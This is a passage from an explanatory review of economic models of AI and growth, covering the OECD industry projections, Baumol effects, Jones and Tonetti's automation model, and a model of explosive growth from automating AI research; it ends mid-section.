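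Potlogea and Ho concluded from their simulations that Baumol effects are weaker than they had expected. That conclusion applies to tasks that share one elasticity and go into one product. The simulations did not test what happens when households spend a growing share of their income on goods that AI barely improves.

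## Filippucci, Gal and Schief: AI gains in 65 US industries

Three economists at the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have modelled how buyers divide their spending among different products, which GATE leaves out. They released the first version, *Miracle or Myth?*, in November 2024. In the latest version, *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project gains for 65 US industries and conclude that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth over the next decade. At that upper estimate, TFP would end up about 9% higher than without AI.

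In this paper, AI helps people produce goods and services but does not help researchers find new technology, so it raises productivity only while more firms are adopting it.

### From single tasks to whole industries

The method adapts one that the economist Daron Acemoglu published in 2024. For each industry,

The TFP gain over ten years equals the gain on a task times the share of tasks that AI can help with times the share of firms that use AI.

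If AI makes people 30% more productive at a task, can help with half of an industry's tasks, and 40% of firms use it, the industry's TFP rises by 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 6%.

**The gain on a task** is set at 30% in every industry. In the *Supplemental Appendix* to their 2026 paper, Filippucci, Gal and Schief review seven studies, mostly randomised trials, of work such as customer service, writing and programming. The average gain is 37%, or 31% without the programming studies. These averages mix reductions in the time a task takes with increases in output per hour. A 40% cut in time means 67% more tasks per hour, so the two aren't equivalent. Converting all seven results to output per hour gives an average of 57%. Using 57% instead of 30% would nearly double every projection.

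**The share of tasks**, or exposure, comes from ratings of whether AI could make each task in an occupation significantly faster. In finance, information technology and professional services, the share is 50–80%, depending on whether the AI is a 2023 language model or one with extra software built around it. In farming, mining and construction, it is about 10–30% (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2025, *Macroeconomic productivity gains from Artificial Intelligence in G7 economies*).

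**The share of firms** using AI counts only those that use it regularly in their core business. This share was 5–15% in official surveys in 2024. The first version assumed it would reach 23% or 40% after ten years, based on how quickly firms took up electricity, computers and the internet. The G7 study added a faster path, modelled on mobile phones, in which about 60% of US firms use AI by 2034.

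Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2024), in *The Economic productivity gains through artificial intelligence*, estimate productivity gains over ten years of 1–2% in farming, fishing and mining, and 15–20% in information technology, finance and professional services. The higher figures depend on rapid adoption in those services. If only 40% of an industry's firms used AI, the industry would gain at most 12%, even if AI could help with every task.

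The projection for the whole economy has risen since 2024, when it was 0.25–0.6 points of TFP growth a year, probably mostly because the newer projection assumes faster adoption. On its fastest path, the G7 study projects up to 1.3 points of extra growth in labour productivity (output per hour) for the United States. That is equivalent to about 0.9 points of TFP growth under the first version's assumption that extra investment makes labour productivity grow 1.5 times as much as TFP. Japan and Italy gain at most 0.8 points of labour productivity, partly because the five most exposed sectors make up about 15% of their economies, compared with a quarter in the United States.

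The 30% is the weakest of the three assumptions. It could be too low, because the newest experiment behind it ended in December 2023, before AI agents could complete programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. The formula limits each industry's gain to 30% in a decade, or 2.7% a year, even if every firm uses AI for everything, so it rules out very fast growth by assumption. The 30% could also be too high, because researchers tend to run experiments where AI works well and leave out the cost of reorganising a firm around it.

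### What Baqaee and Farhi add to the weighted sum

Hulten's theorem would add up the industry gains using today's weights. Baqaee and Farhi (2019), in *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks*, extended it to large changes by adding a second term for how the weights themselves move. The simplest case has two sectors that sell only to final buyers, and workers who move freely between them. If one sector has a share s of spending and its productivity rises by a while the other's stays constant, then

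rise in output ≈ s × a − ½ × (1 − ε) × s × (1 − s) × a²,

where both rises are in logarithms. The first term is Hulten's weighted sum and the second is the Baumol effect. It contains s(1 − s)a², the variance of productivity gains across the economy, as in Ngai and Pissarides's model, so it is tiny for small changes. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a sector that has a quarter of spending, it removes about 3% of the gain if productivity rises by 20%, and 13% if productivity doubles.

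When a is negative, the second term still lowers output, so it makes losses larger. If oil becomes scarce and buyers can't easily replace it, oil takes a growing share of spending and each further cut in supply lowers output more. Baqaee and Farhi calculated that such effects almost tripled the estimated impact of the 1970s oil shocks on world output. The growing weight of slow sectors also took 20 percentage points off US TFP growth between 1948 and 2014, or at most 0.3 points a year.

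The OECD economists' full theory also covers supply chains, and they apply it to the 65 industries. Each industry combines labour and capital with purchases from other industries, and households choose among the final products. The gain for the whole economy has three parts: industries become more productive, they pass on cheaper inputs to their customers, and their weights in the total shift.

### When the Baumol effect is small

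Filippucci and colleagues compared five scenarios in 2024. The first three are their main ones.

| Scenario | Buyers' elasticity | Labour and capital | Baumol effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 23% of firms use AI | Close to one | Move freely | Very small |
| 2. 40% of firms use AI, and it helps with more tasks | Close to one | Move freely | Very small |
| 3. As in 2, but knowledge-intensive industries adopt faster | Very low | Cannot change industry | Lowers the gain |
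| 4. TFP doubles in the four most exposed sectors | Very low | Cannot change industry | Removes a third of the gain |
| 5. AI combined with robots also helps with manual work | Very low | Cannot change industry | None |

Scenario 5 has the same inflexible buyers and workers as scenario 4, but it has no Baumol effect because inflexibility does harm only when progress is uneven, and in this scenario every part of the economy gains.

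Filippucci and colleagues conclude that the drag from uneven progress stays small if either the elasticity is high enough or labour and capital can move freely. When workers can move, the formula multiplies the variance by ½ × (1 − ε), which is never more than a half, however low the elasticity. When they can't, the formula has (1 − ε) ÷ ε in place of (1 − ε). That ratio is only 0.11 for an elasticity of 0.9, but it is 1 for an elasticity of 0.5 and 4 for an elasticity of 0.2.

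The next table shows the exact rise in output for a simple economy without supply chains. A quarter of spending goes to sectors that AI helps a lot, and productivity in the other sectors rises by 2%.

| Elasticity | Fast sectors gain 20%, workers move | Fast sectors gain 20%, workers stuck | Fast sectors double, workers move | Fast sectors double, workers stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 20.7% | 20.7% |
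| 0.9 | 6.2% | 6.2% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.1% | 6.0% | 18.3% | 16.2% |
| 0.2 | 6.0% | 5.3% | 17.0% | 9.0% |

Filippucci and colleagues show that growth would be slower if workers stayed in the sectors where productivity is rising. This contradicts a common description of Baumol's disease, in which growth slows because workers drift into stagnant sectors, although that drift does appear as a loss in standard growth accounts.

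Suppose productivity doubles in legal services and the other fast sectors, and the elasticity is 0.5. If workers stay in their sectors, lawyers produce twice as many contracts as before, and the price of a contract has to fall to about a quarter of what it was before clients will buy them all. Output in slow sectors such as nursing and construction grows by only 2%. If workers can move, nearly a quarter of those in the fast sectors leave. Output then rises by about 54% in the fast sectors and 10% in the slow ones, and total output is higher than if workers had stayed.

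Over ten years, the movement of workers between industries will probably fall between the two cases. Few lawyers retrain as nurses, but students choose different courses and older workers retire. Scenario 4 assumes that nobody changes industry for a decade, so it probably overstates the drag from such uneven gains.

The small Baumol effect also depends on productivity gains being modest. In the table, the worst case removes about a seventh of the rise in output when productivity in the fast sectors grows 20%, as in the higher OECD projections, and more than half when it doubles. If software improved several-fold while other sectors stood still, the gain would be far outside the range in which the effect is small.

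### How readily buyers substitute between sectors

Economists agree more on the low elasticity between broad groups than on the elasticity for the industries AI would change. *Baumol's Climate Disease* (2023), a study of how climate damage interacts with slow-growing sectors, reports that existing research consistently finds a low elasticity between goods and services. Nordhaus's estimates for narrower categories of US consumption were higher, at 0.56 and 0.81.

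Computer manufacturing is a more direct comparison. Between 1995 and 2007, its TFP in the United States rose by around 800%, while its share of GDP fell from 2.2% to 1.7%. Under Ngai and Pissarides's rule, such a small fall in share after a ninefold rise in productivity implies an elasticity of about 0.88, close to the 0.83 implied by the fall in all IT income since 2000. If the same elasticity applied to AI, the Baumol effect would be small even if productivity doubled.

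New uses for computers raised demand, which biases the estimated elasticity upward. Manufacturers also moved production to Asia, which lowered the US share for reasons unrelated to the elasticity and biases the estimate downward.

Demand for knowledge-intensive services may not respond to price as demand for computers does. Filippucci and colleagues suggest that it may be particularly unresponsive in legal services and accounting, where AI could help a great deal. A company needs only one set of audited accounts a year, even if the price halves. However, people who cannot afford a lawyer today might hire one at half the price.

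Much of this work is also sold to other firms. The OECD model has separate elasticities for firms' choices between inputs, but the low-elasticity scenarios lower only the elasticity for final buyers. If firms also found their inputs hard to replace, uneven progress could reduce the overall gains by more than these scenarios indicate.

### Faster health care or faster software

The industry weights also show where a speed-up would raise growth most. In the earlier example, where software had 5% of spending and the elasticity was 0.5, raising software's growth from 10% to 19% a year initially added 0.45 percentage points to aggregate growth.

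As an illustration, suppose AI instead raises productivity growth in health care from 1% to 3%, and health care accounts for 18% of spending. The initial effect is 0.18 × 2 = 0.36 percentage points, somewhat less than for software.

| | Growth at the start | Growth after 10 years | Growth after 20 years | Rise in output over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 1.45% | 1.29% | 1.19% | 30% |
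| Software grows 19% instead of 10% | 1.90% | 1.38% | 1.16% | 33% |
| Health care grows 3% instead of 1% | 1.81% | 1.64% | 1.51% | 39% |

The economy with faster progress in health care is growing faster within two years and has higher output after about three and a half. Health care's share of spending declines only slowly, unlike software's.

Two extra percentage points a year are a lot for health care, because over a decade they compound to 22%, more than the OECD economists project even for finance. Health care also has to sustain that pace for 20 years, which would require continuing advances in treatment as well as faster paperwork.

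Their projections leave out such advances. In a 2025 presentation, Filippucci and colleagues said that sustained long-run growth depends critically on whether AI boosts innovation.

Other economists have tried to include research. Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues presented a model with a separate innovation sector that supplies the rest of the economy at the American Economic Association's *AI and Productivity* (2026), a conference session where the OECD economists also presented. In the model's central estimates, AI adds up to 1 percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States and about 0.3 points in Europe. The US figure is below the OECD's top estimate of 1.3 points. But it is based on recent trends in investment and productivity, so it would miss a sudden acceleration in research.

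### Finland and developing economies

Models of other economies account for how investment responds to AI or how demand shifts as people grow richer. *GenAI, Growth, and the Multi-Sector Multipliers* (Kuusi, 2025) simulates Finland's economy with many industries, investors who look ahead, and the same 30% gain per task. With cautious assumptions about adoption, AI adds 0.14 percentage points a year to GDP growth over ten years, twice Acemoglu's estimate with similar inputs. With wider adoption, it adds 0.44 points.

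Part of the difference from Acemoglu comes from investment. In Kuusi's simulations, labour productivity rises 1.75 to 1.94 times as much as TFP, while Acemoglu and the OECD economists assume a ratio of 1.5. Industries also benefit from buying from one another at lower prices.

Kuusi gets a much larger effect when AI also replaces labour. If one percentage point of income shifts from workers to information technology, GDP grows 3.1% a year instead of 1.8%. Kuusi notes that there is little evidence so far of such permanent shifts. The result mainly shows how sensitive these models are to the automation share, which the OECD economists do not vary.

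Kuusi also expects AI to ease the Baumol effect. Services have been among the slow sectors for decades, so if AI speeds them up, progress becomes more even. The OECD economists worry that AI will worsen the effect, because it helps some services much more than others. Figures that Yan Liu of the World Bank collected for 1950–2010 show that worldwide labour productivity grew about 3% a year in farming and 2.8% in manufacturing, but only 1.5% in high-skill services and 1.1% in other services. Both views can be right, because AI that speeds up finance and law would bring them closer to manufacturing while leaving restaurants and care homes further behind.

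Liu (2024), in *Generative AI*, used a growth model with these four sectors to study how AI might affect developing countries. As buyers in the model get richer, they devote a smaller share of their spending to food and a larger share to services. This helps high-skill services keep their share of spending even as AI makes them cheaper, which works against the Baumol effect.

In the first scenario, AI raises productivity growth by 50% in high-skill services alone, which adds little to overall growth. Real income at first grows 0.046 percentage points a year faster, but the boost gradually fades. After 100 years, income is 2.4% higher than without AI. If the initial boost had lasted, the gain would have been about 4.7%, so the fading removes roughly half of it. A ten-year projection would leave out most of that loss.

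The gain is much larger if AI raises productivity growth in all four sectors, with the largest increase in high-skill services. Income after a century is then 19% higher, or 28% higher if AI also leads to new products that change what people want to buy. Liu counts health care and education among the low-skill services, because they are hard to trade and use little digital technology, so AI does not help them in the first scenario.

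The model has no capital and no trade in inputs between industries, and adding either could raise these figures. Liu is more concerned about jobs. As AI reduces the number of workers needed in high-skill services, employment in those services may peak earlier and at lower incomes than it did in rich countries. Liu calls this "premature de-professionalization". Countries that adopt AI late could lose such work to others and depend more on farming, commodities and low-paid services.

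## Jones and Tonetti: what fully automated software would add to growth

The OECD economists' formula caps each industry's gain at 30% in a decade. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford remove the cap and ask what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at everything software does today. GDP would rise by about 2%. But in one of the paper's simulations, income becomes infinite before 2060. Both results come from the same model, which Jones and Tonetti first fitted to US data going back to 1950.

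The paper is a preliminary draft, and its numbers keep changing. The numbers below come from version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, unless another date is given. Jones's slides for a talk in May contain somewhat faster simulations. In July, Bayesian Investor quoted an elasticity between tasks of 0.2 instead of the March version's 0.3, so the authors have probably revised that too.

### When a machine takes over a task

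As in the model of Aghion and colleagues, output combines many essential tasks with an elasticity of substitution ε below one. Jones and Tonetti add that machines and people each have their own productivity at every task, and that these productivities can change over time. Either can do a given task, so a firm uses whichever is cheaper.

Suppose a welder earns $20 an hour and finishes 6 seams, while a robot rents for $40 an hour and finishes 10. A seam costs $3.33 by hand and $4 by robot, so the welder keeps the job. When the robot reaches 12 seams an hour, the costs are equal and the firm switches. The switch itself adds nothing to productivity, because a seam still costs $3.33. The gain comes in later years, because the robot keeps improving and the welder would have improved very little.

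This leads to a simple equation. Let m be the yearly growth in machines' productivity at the tasks they already do, and p the growth in people's productivity at theirs, with both including any general improvement that helps every task equally. Then

TFP growth = p + capital's share of income × (m − p).

Statistics on income and output give TFP growth and capital's share, but not m or p. Jones and Tonetti therefore start from the effective productivity of labour, which grew 2.3% a year in US private business. It may have grown because people became better at their tasks or because automation left them with fewer tasks. With an ε of 0.3, automating 1% of the tasks people still do raises labour's effective productivity by 1 ÷ (1 − 0.3) = 1.43%. If firms automated 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year, automation alone would raise it by 2.4% a year, slightly more than the actual increase. That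 would leave −0.1% a year for p, and machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

The same data seem to show capital becoming 1% less effective every year, which is surprising for a period that includes the spread of computers. Automation could explain this apparent decline, because even as machines improved, firms spread them over more and more tasks.

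The 3.6 points are a minimum because Jones and Tonetti assume that firms first automate the tasks that use the most labour. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines can easily do many things that people find hard, such as playing chess, but are bad at walking or handling objects. The assumption is reasonable, but nobody has tested it on these data.

| Sector | TFP growth per year | Remaining human tasks automated per year | Machines' lead over people, at least | TFP growth lost without new automation, at least |
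|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business, 1950–2023 | 1.2% | 1.7% | 3.6 points | 87% |
| Agriculture, 1950–2021 | 3.3% | 2.0% | 3.2 points | 28% |
| Computers and electronics, 1987–2017 | 12.8% | 4.2% | 9.5 points | 20% |
| Motor vehicles, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 2.4% | 5.5 points | 57% |
| Retail trade, 1987–2017 | 1.7% | 1.6% | 8.5 points | 50% |
| Software and other publishing, 1987–2017 | 1.8% | 3.2% | 3.8 points | 50% |

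The last column shows how much TFP growth would have been lost if firms had stopped giving machines new tasks. If they had stopped in 1950, the tasks machines already did would still have become cheaper, and capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023 instead of reaching 42%. The machines' lead would then have applied to an ever smaller part of the economy, and private business would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth. The losses are smaller for most industries, mainly because their freeze begins in 1987 and the losses have less time to build up.

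Measured productivity in the software industry grew about as slowly as in retail. The fast technical progress that people associate with software shows up in the figures for computer hardware. Software's measured growth may be slow partly because the statistics group it with other publishing and because improvements in a program are hard to measure.

### ChatGPT as a historian of automation

No statistical office records which tasks machines performed in 1950, so Jones and Tonetti used Deep Research, an OpenAI system that looks up sources and writes reports, to search the literature on each industry. They asked it to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in a sector, all of which people could in principle do, and then to estimate how far firms had automated each task at roughly ten-year intervals. They averaged the answers. The estimated share of tasks automated in private business rose from 33%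 in 1950 to 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023.

The main findings depend heavily on these percentages. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the machines' minimum lead in private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, and in software it falls below zero. Changing ε to 0.1 or 0.5 moves the private business figure less, to 2.2 or 6.2. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called the use of ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. The smallest lead they found in any sector fell from five points in that draft to about three in the March one. They plan to repeat the queries many times to measure how much the answers vary.

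Repetition won't reveal an error that the system makes every time. The instructions for motor vehicles also restrict the list to tasks that existed both in 1950 and today. This leaves out work that people have taken up since 1950, so it may overstate the pace of automation. The printed instructions also include a request to consider what fraction of farms had automated each car-making task, evidently left over from the agriculture version.

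### Unlimited software at today's tasks

The calculation for software needs none of this history, only an expenditure share and an elasticity. With an ε of 0.5, the CES function takes the form

1 ÷ output = a ÷ software tasks + b ÷ all other tasks,

where a and b are constants. Each term's fraction of the total equals that group's share of spending. Set output at 100, so the left side is 0.01. Software's 2% share makes its term 0.0002, and everything else accounts for 0.0098. If software tasks become infinitely productive, their term drops to zero and output rises to 1 ÷ 0.0098, or 102. For any elasticity below one, the same steps multiply output by

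(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(ε ÷ (1 − ε)),

where s is the initial cost share of the tasks that improve. When s is small, the percentage gain is roughly s × ε ÷ (1 − ε). It therefore equals the share itself only if ε is 0.5. Jones uses the 2% figure in his talks, but at the paper's own baseline of 0.3 the gain is less than 1%.

Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive work, which they assume earns half of labour's pay, or about a third of GDP. The table gives output as a multiple of its original level. The last column extends their calculation to the case where software's workers and equipment move to other tasks.

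| Elasticity ε | Software infinitely productive | All cognitive work infinitely productive | Software, with its freed inputs moving elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.002 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| 0.3 | 1.009 | 1.19 | 1.03 |
| 0.5 | 1.02 | 1.5 | 1.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.06 | 3.4 | 1.08 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 38 | 1.22 |

The paper gives the 19% gain from cognitive work as 18%. According to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026), cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs in the published version of Jones's essay, and the gain is still 19%. Those numbers fit an elasticity (ε) of 0.2, so the larger share and the lower elasticity happen to offset each other.

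The conclusion for software changes little with the elasticity. Even with an elasticity of 0.83, the value implied by the fall in information technology's share of income since 2000, infinite productivity in software would raise GDP by only about 10%. The result for cognitive work depends almost entirely on the elasticity. Jones and Tonetti cite a review that favours a value of 0.3 between capital and labour, and newer studies with values from 0.4 to 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper limits on ε because firms in the data could also respond to prices by automating tasks, which makes capital and labour look more interchangeable than the tasks are.

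The formula also assumes that workers don't change tasks. Once machines do all cognitive work at no cost, half of the labour force (measured by pay) has nothing to do, and the formula leaves out what these people could produce elsewhere. If they all took up physical tasks and were as productive as the current workers, labour in those tasks would double. With an ε of 0.3 and the same capital, output would then rise by 48% instead of 19%. Few accountants could quickly become as good as current electricians, so the short-run gain probably lies between 19% and 48%. The higher ceilings in the model of Aghion and colleagues also assume that people concentrate on the tasks machines can't do.

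A larger omission is that the calculation covers only what software does now. The 2% share comes from the publishing industries, which accounted for less than 1.7% of GDP in 2021, so it misses programmers who work for banks, hospitals and carmakers. More important, almost free programming would let firms automate work that people still do. By Jones and Tonetti's own accounting, giving machines new tasks produced most of the growth since 1950. The 2% is therefore the value of perfecting existing software, and is little guide to how much an AI programmer would add by finding new uses for it.

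### Two simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti let new ideas determine how fast automation proceeds. Their ideas production function is the familiar one with a β of 3, except that research spending, a fixed fraction of GDP, replaces researchers. Each 1% increase in the stock of ideas makes machines 4.13% more productive at every task and people 0.5% more productive. Machines start out much better at some tasks than at others, so they become cheaper than people at one task after another. More automation raises output, which pays for more research, which further improves the machines.

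The two scenarios differ in how strongly ideas improve machines. In the first, machines improve about 4.1% a year at the start, which Jones and Tonetti estimate is the historical average for private business. In the second, every machine in the economy improves about 10% a year, as machines in the computer industry did. People improve 0.5% a year in both scenarios, a figure the authors chose by introspection. The population grows 1% a year, and people invest 20% of output.

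We can't tell from history whether machines will eventually do every task, so each scenario has three versions. Under full automation, machines take over the last human task at some finite date. Under asymptotic automation, the baseline, people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it. Under incomplete automation, people keep 3% of tasks for ever.

| | Machines improve as in the past | All machines improve like computers |
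|---|---|---|
| Growth of income per person at the start (2020) | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% in 2030, 9.6% in 2040 |
| Income compared with steady 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040, 7.4 times in 2050 |
| Long run, full automation | Growth explodes | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
| Long run, asymptotic automation | Growth rises very slowly towards 19% | Income becomes infinite before 2060 |
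| Long run, incomplete automation | Growth falls towards 0.5% | Growth falls towards 0.5% |

In the historical scenario, the three versions are indistinguishable for 75 years. In *Past Automation and Future AI*, a summary of a seminar on the January draft, Balsinde (2026) puts the explosion under full automation about two centuries away. Whether a few tasks will always need people therefore hardly affects forecasts for this century, unless machines start improving much faster.

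Two of the paper's figures for this scenario are slightly inconsistent. An economy that accelerates steadily and is 13% ahead of its old trend in 2060 must already be growing about 2.6% a year by then, so the paper's growth rate of 2.5% in 2075 looks slightly low. The gain by 2060 also varies between drafts, from 19% in January to 13% in March and 15% in the May slides. These differences are all small compared with the gap between the scenarios.

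The revision to the computer scenario is larger. In the May slides, growth reaches 7.3% and then 13.0%, compared with 6.1% and 9.6% in the March version. Both simulations start in 2020 with growth at more than twice the usual American rate, which did not happen, so the dates make more sense as years after machines everywhere begin to improve at the computer industry's pace. On that reading, growth in the March version approaches 10% after 20 years and explodes after a little less than 40.

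### How close the model is to exploding

In the asymptotic version, capital's share of income settles at about 36%. Whether growth explodes depends on the strength of the feedback from ideas to output and back to ideas:

feedback = (0.5 + k × capital's income ÷ labour's income) ÷ β,

where k is the percentage by which 1% more ideas improves machines. For the historical scenario this is (0.5 + 4.13 × 0.57) ÷ 3 = 0.95. Below one, growth settles at a constant rate equal to the feedback times population growth, divided by one minus the feedback, which here is 19% a year. For the computer scenario, k is 9.96 and the feedback is 2.06, so growth explodes.

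The historical economy is very close to the threshold for explosive growth. A long-run capital share of 38% instead of 36% would push the feedback above one, and the paper's data show a share of 42% in 2023. A β below about 2.85 would also push the feedback above one, and nobody can measure β that precisely. The data therefore can't establish whether growth would settle at 19% or explode.

Crossing the threshold would not bring the explosion soon. Jones and Tonetti roughly estimate the wait as 1 ÷ ((feedback − 1) × initial growth rate). If β were 2, the feedback in the historical scenario would be 1.43, and with initial growth of 2% the wait would be about 117 years. For the computer scenario the formula gives 23 years, but in the full simulation the explosion takes almost 40. Much of the difference arises because the formula leaves out most of the drag from tasks that people still perform.

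### Fast progress everywhere

The second scenario describes an economy in which tractors, surgical equipment and machines on building sites all improve as fast as computers did, so it is not a forecast of what happens if AI speeds up software and computing. Jones called it "Moore's Law Everywhere" in his slides, after the rule that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years.

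The model also cannot represent one field pulling ahead of the others. It has one ideas production function and one stock of ideas, and an extra idea improves every machine by the same percentage. A breakthrough in chip design helps the machines in a hospital as much as those in a data centre. Machines become good enough to take over different tasks at different times, but all automated tasks then improve at the same rate, and only the tasks people still do improve more slowly.

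A rough calculation with the paper's numbers suggests how uneven progress would affect growth. Suppose machines improve at the computer industry's pace in tasks that earn a quarter of capital's income and at the historical pace in the rest, while capital's share of total income stays at 35%. At first, the faster machines add 0.35 × 0.25 × 5.9 = 0.5 percentage points to yearly TFP growth. If ε is 0.3 and these machines take over no new tasks, their share of capital's income falls from 25% to 13% in 20 years, and the extra growth falls by half. The total gain is still much more than 2% of GDP, but growth stays far below the rates in the second scenario.

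### Where the critics would change the model

In an essay on the January draft, Coey writes that nothing in the model is specific to AI, since a growth economist would have recognized its parts ten years ago. He accepts the model as a measurement of past automation but questions its use as a forecast. He first objects that the model spreads ideas evenly over all tasks, although companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at bottlenecks, where prices rise most.

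Jones and Tonetti include no such incentive in their simulations, though they acknowledge that research effort would presumably have shifted if automation had stopped in 1950. But the data they fitted the model to already reflect past incentives. Nursing, teaching and live music have been getting more expensive for generations, and inventors have always been free to try to make them cheaper. The objection therefore also has to assume that AI will make research on these tasks easier, not just more profitable.

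Coey thinks that might happen, because AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work and choose more promising experiments. In the model, this would lower β or raise the progress made per dollar of research. A lower β alone takes a long time to speed up growth, as the 117-year wait shows. A large jump in research productivity could do so much sooner, but neither scenario includes one. He also points out that the model cannot specifically represent AI that improves AI, because it does not separate ideas for improving AI from other ideas.

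He also proposes adding digital workers, which companies could accumulate through investment. The model can already represent them as machines that do tasks instead of people. But digital workers would suddenly become cheaper than people at thousands of tasks, whereas the simulations assume that automation advances smoothly from its historical pace. If AI agents can do most of an office's work within a few years, that assumption is wrong, even if the model's equations are correct.

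Coey also doubts the assumption that a task is done entirely by a machine or entirely by a person. A nurse who uses AI to decide which patient to see first may get steadily better at the job without handing it over to the machine. Jones and Tonetti would divide the nurse's work more finely and call the decision an automated task. They argue that a graduate today would probably be little better than a graduate in 1950 at inverting matrices or writing essays without a computer. The choice between these two ways of describing the work matters most when automation is incomplete. Long-run growth then falls to the rate at which people improve, so if machines could raise that rate from 0.5% to 2% a year, growth would never drop below today's rate.

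Bayesian Investor objects to the fixed list of tasks. Jones and Tonetti address this concern in their paper by treating a new kind of work as a new procedure for an old task. For example, farmers have always had to till the soil, first by hand, then with an ox and now with a satellite-guided tractor. If tasks are complements, they argue, adding truly new ones could even reduce output, because each would be another link that might fail. They also tried a version in which people invent products that require new tasks, but it was much more complicated and made many of the same predictions.

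The single final product, which the model shares with GATE, is harder to defend. It makes every task essential to consumption, investment and research, so a shortage of kindergarten teachers slows the production of chips. Bayesian Investor makes the related point that care for people with dementia may resist automation but isn't needed for the expansion of Elon Musk's companies. In a model with separate sectors, slow automation of care would limit what families can buy, while factories and laboratories could keep growing. GDP growth would still slow if families spent most of their income on care, but this would not make the machines needed for research scarce.

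### Robots by 2030

Jones and Tonetti list tasks that people seem likely to keep doing for several decades, including rewiring a renovated building, negotiating a delicate business deal and running a kindergarten classroom. Bayesian Investor expects machines to outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that are necessary for growth, because AI is now general enough, in Bayesian Investor's view, that robots mainly need more ordinary hardware engineering, computing power and training data. The data behind Jones and Tonetti's estimates end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show such a change.

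Jones's counterexample is the self-driving car, which has taken more than 20 years to develop since the US military's 2005 driving competition. It shows that ordinary use can come long after a successful demonstration. It is weaker evidence about robots that learn many tasks with one system, because engineers built the early self-driving cars only to drive. Bayesian Investor infers the speed of physical automation largely from AI's progress on cognitive tasks, and that inference is the least certain step in the forecast.

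Bayesian Investor also claims that the elasticity stops mattering once human labour is no longer the weak link. This is true in Jones and Tonetti's model, where all machines improve at the same rate. With uneven progress the elasticity still matters, because an automated task can improve slowly and become the weak link itself, as Aghion and colleagues showed with power plants. The blogger expects limits of this kind, especially in energy. Conversable Economist adds other limits that the model leaves out, namely land, natural resources and slow organisational change.

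Full automation by 2030 would not by itself produce the blogger's growth of at least 30% by 2040. In the fully automated economy modeled by Aghion and colleagues, if people invest 20% of output, capital wears out at 5% a year and machines improve 10% a year, growth would reach 30% only if each unit of capital produced about three times as much output as it does at the start of Jones and Tonetti's simulations. Robots would have to do all human work and be cheap enough to multiply quickly, or people would have to invest a much larger share of what the robots produced.

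## Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek: the condition for explosive growth

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (National Bureau of Economic Research Working Paper 35155, April 2026), Davidson, Halperin and colleagues divide research into three kinds: AI software, computer chips (hardware) and everything else. Each kind has its own returns to research and its own automation share, whereas Jones and Tonetti model a single stock of ideas. The paper's central result is a formula for how much work AI has to take over, and in which fields, before growth explodes.

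### From one technology to two

Take AI software on a fixed stock of chips. Its ideas production function has the form that MacAskill and Moorhouse used,

growth rate of software = c × effort^λ × software^(−β),

and the returns to research, r, equal λ ÷ β. If AI does the research, software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so effort rises in step with software. The growth rate then varies with software^(λ − β), and it keeps rising if λ is larger than β, which means that r is above one.

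If AI can do only a fraction f of the research tasks, and tasks combine with an elasticity of substitution of one, doubling the AI researchers multiplies effort by 2^f. Growth then explodes if f × r is above one. When r is 2, this requires AI to do more than half of the tasks, and when r is 1, growth only stays constant even if AI does all of them.

Chips are the second technology. The amount of AI labour is software efficiency times chip efficiency times the number of chips. Improving either software or chips therefore speeds up research on the other, so growth can explode even if neither field would be enough alone.

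### Why the largest eigenvalue matters

When there are several technologies, a table can show how much each one speeds up research on each of the others. The numbers here are invented for illustration. "Yearly progress" means the absolute gain in a year, not the growth rate.

| | Effect of 1% better software | Effect of 1% better chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly progress in software | +0.5% | +0.2% |
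| Yearly progress in chips | +1.8% | +0.5% |

Neither technology could sustain its own growth. If software improves by 1%, its yearly progress rises by only 0.5%, so its growth rate falls. The same is true of chips.

But suppose software improves by 1% and chips by 3%. Yearly progress in software then rises by 0.5 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.1%, and yearly progress in chips by 1.8 + 3 × 0.5 = 3.3%. In both fields, yearly progress rises 1.1 times as much as the technology improved, so both growth rates go up, and they go up again in the next round. This factor of 1.1 is the table's largest eigenvalue. Because it multiplies both improvements equally, their ratio stays at one to three, and an economy that starts with a different ratio drifts towards this one. Growth explodes if the largest eigenvalue is above one, stays constant if it equals one, and fades if it is below one.

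The influence has to run in both directions. If better chips didn't help software research, the largest eigenvalue would drop to 0.5, no matter how much software helped chip designers. This matters for fields such as biology, because AI software may help researchers find a drug, but finding the drug doesn't improve the software.

Economists had studied such innovation networks before. Rachel Ngai, co-author of the earlier model of structural change, and Roberto Samaniego used one to ask why productivity grows faster in some industries than in others. Ernest Liu and Song Ma asked how a country should divide its research among fields that build on one another. Both pairs ruled out explosive growth by assuming links between fields that let growth settle at a constant rate. For example, if the effects in each row of the table add up to no more than one, the largest eigenvalue cannot exceed one.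 The assumption was sensible while people did the research, because a better machine tool does not add researchers, but better technology does add them once AI does part of the work.

### Output that pays for more chips

AI labour also grows when people buy more chips, and a richer economy can buy more. In the model, output depends on general technology A, capital and labour:

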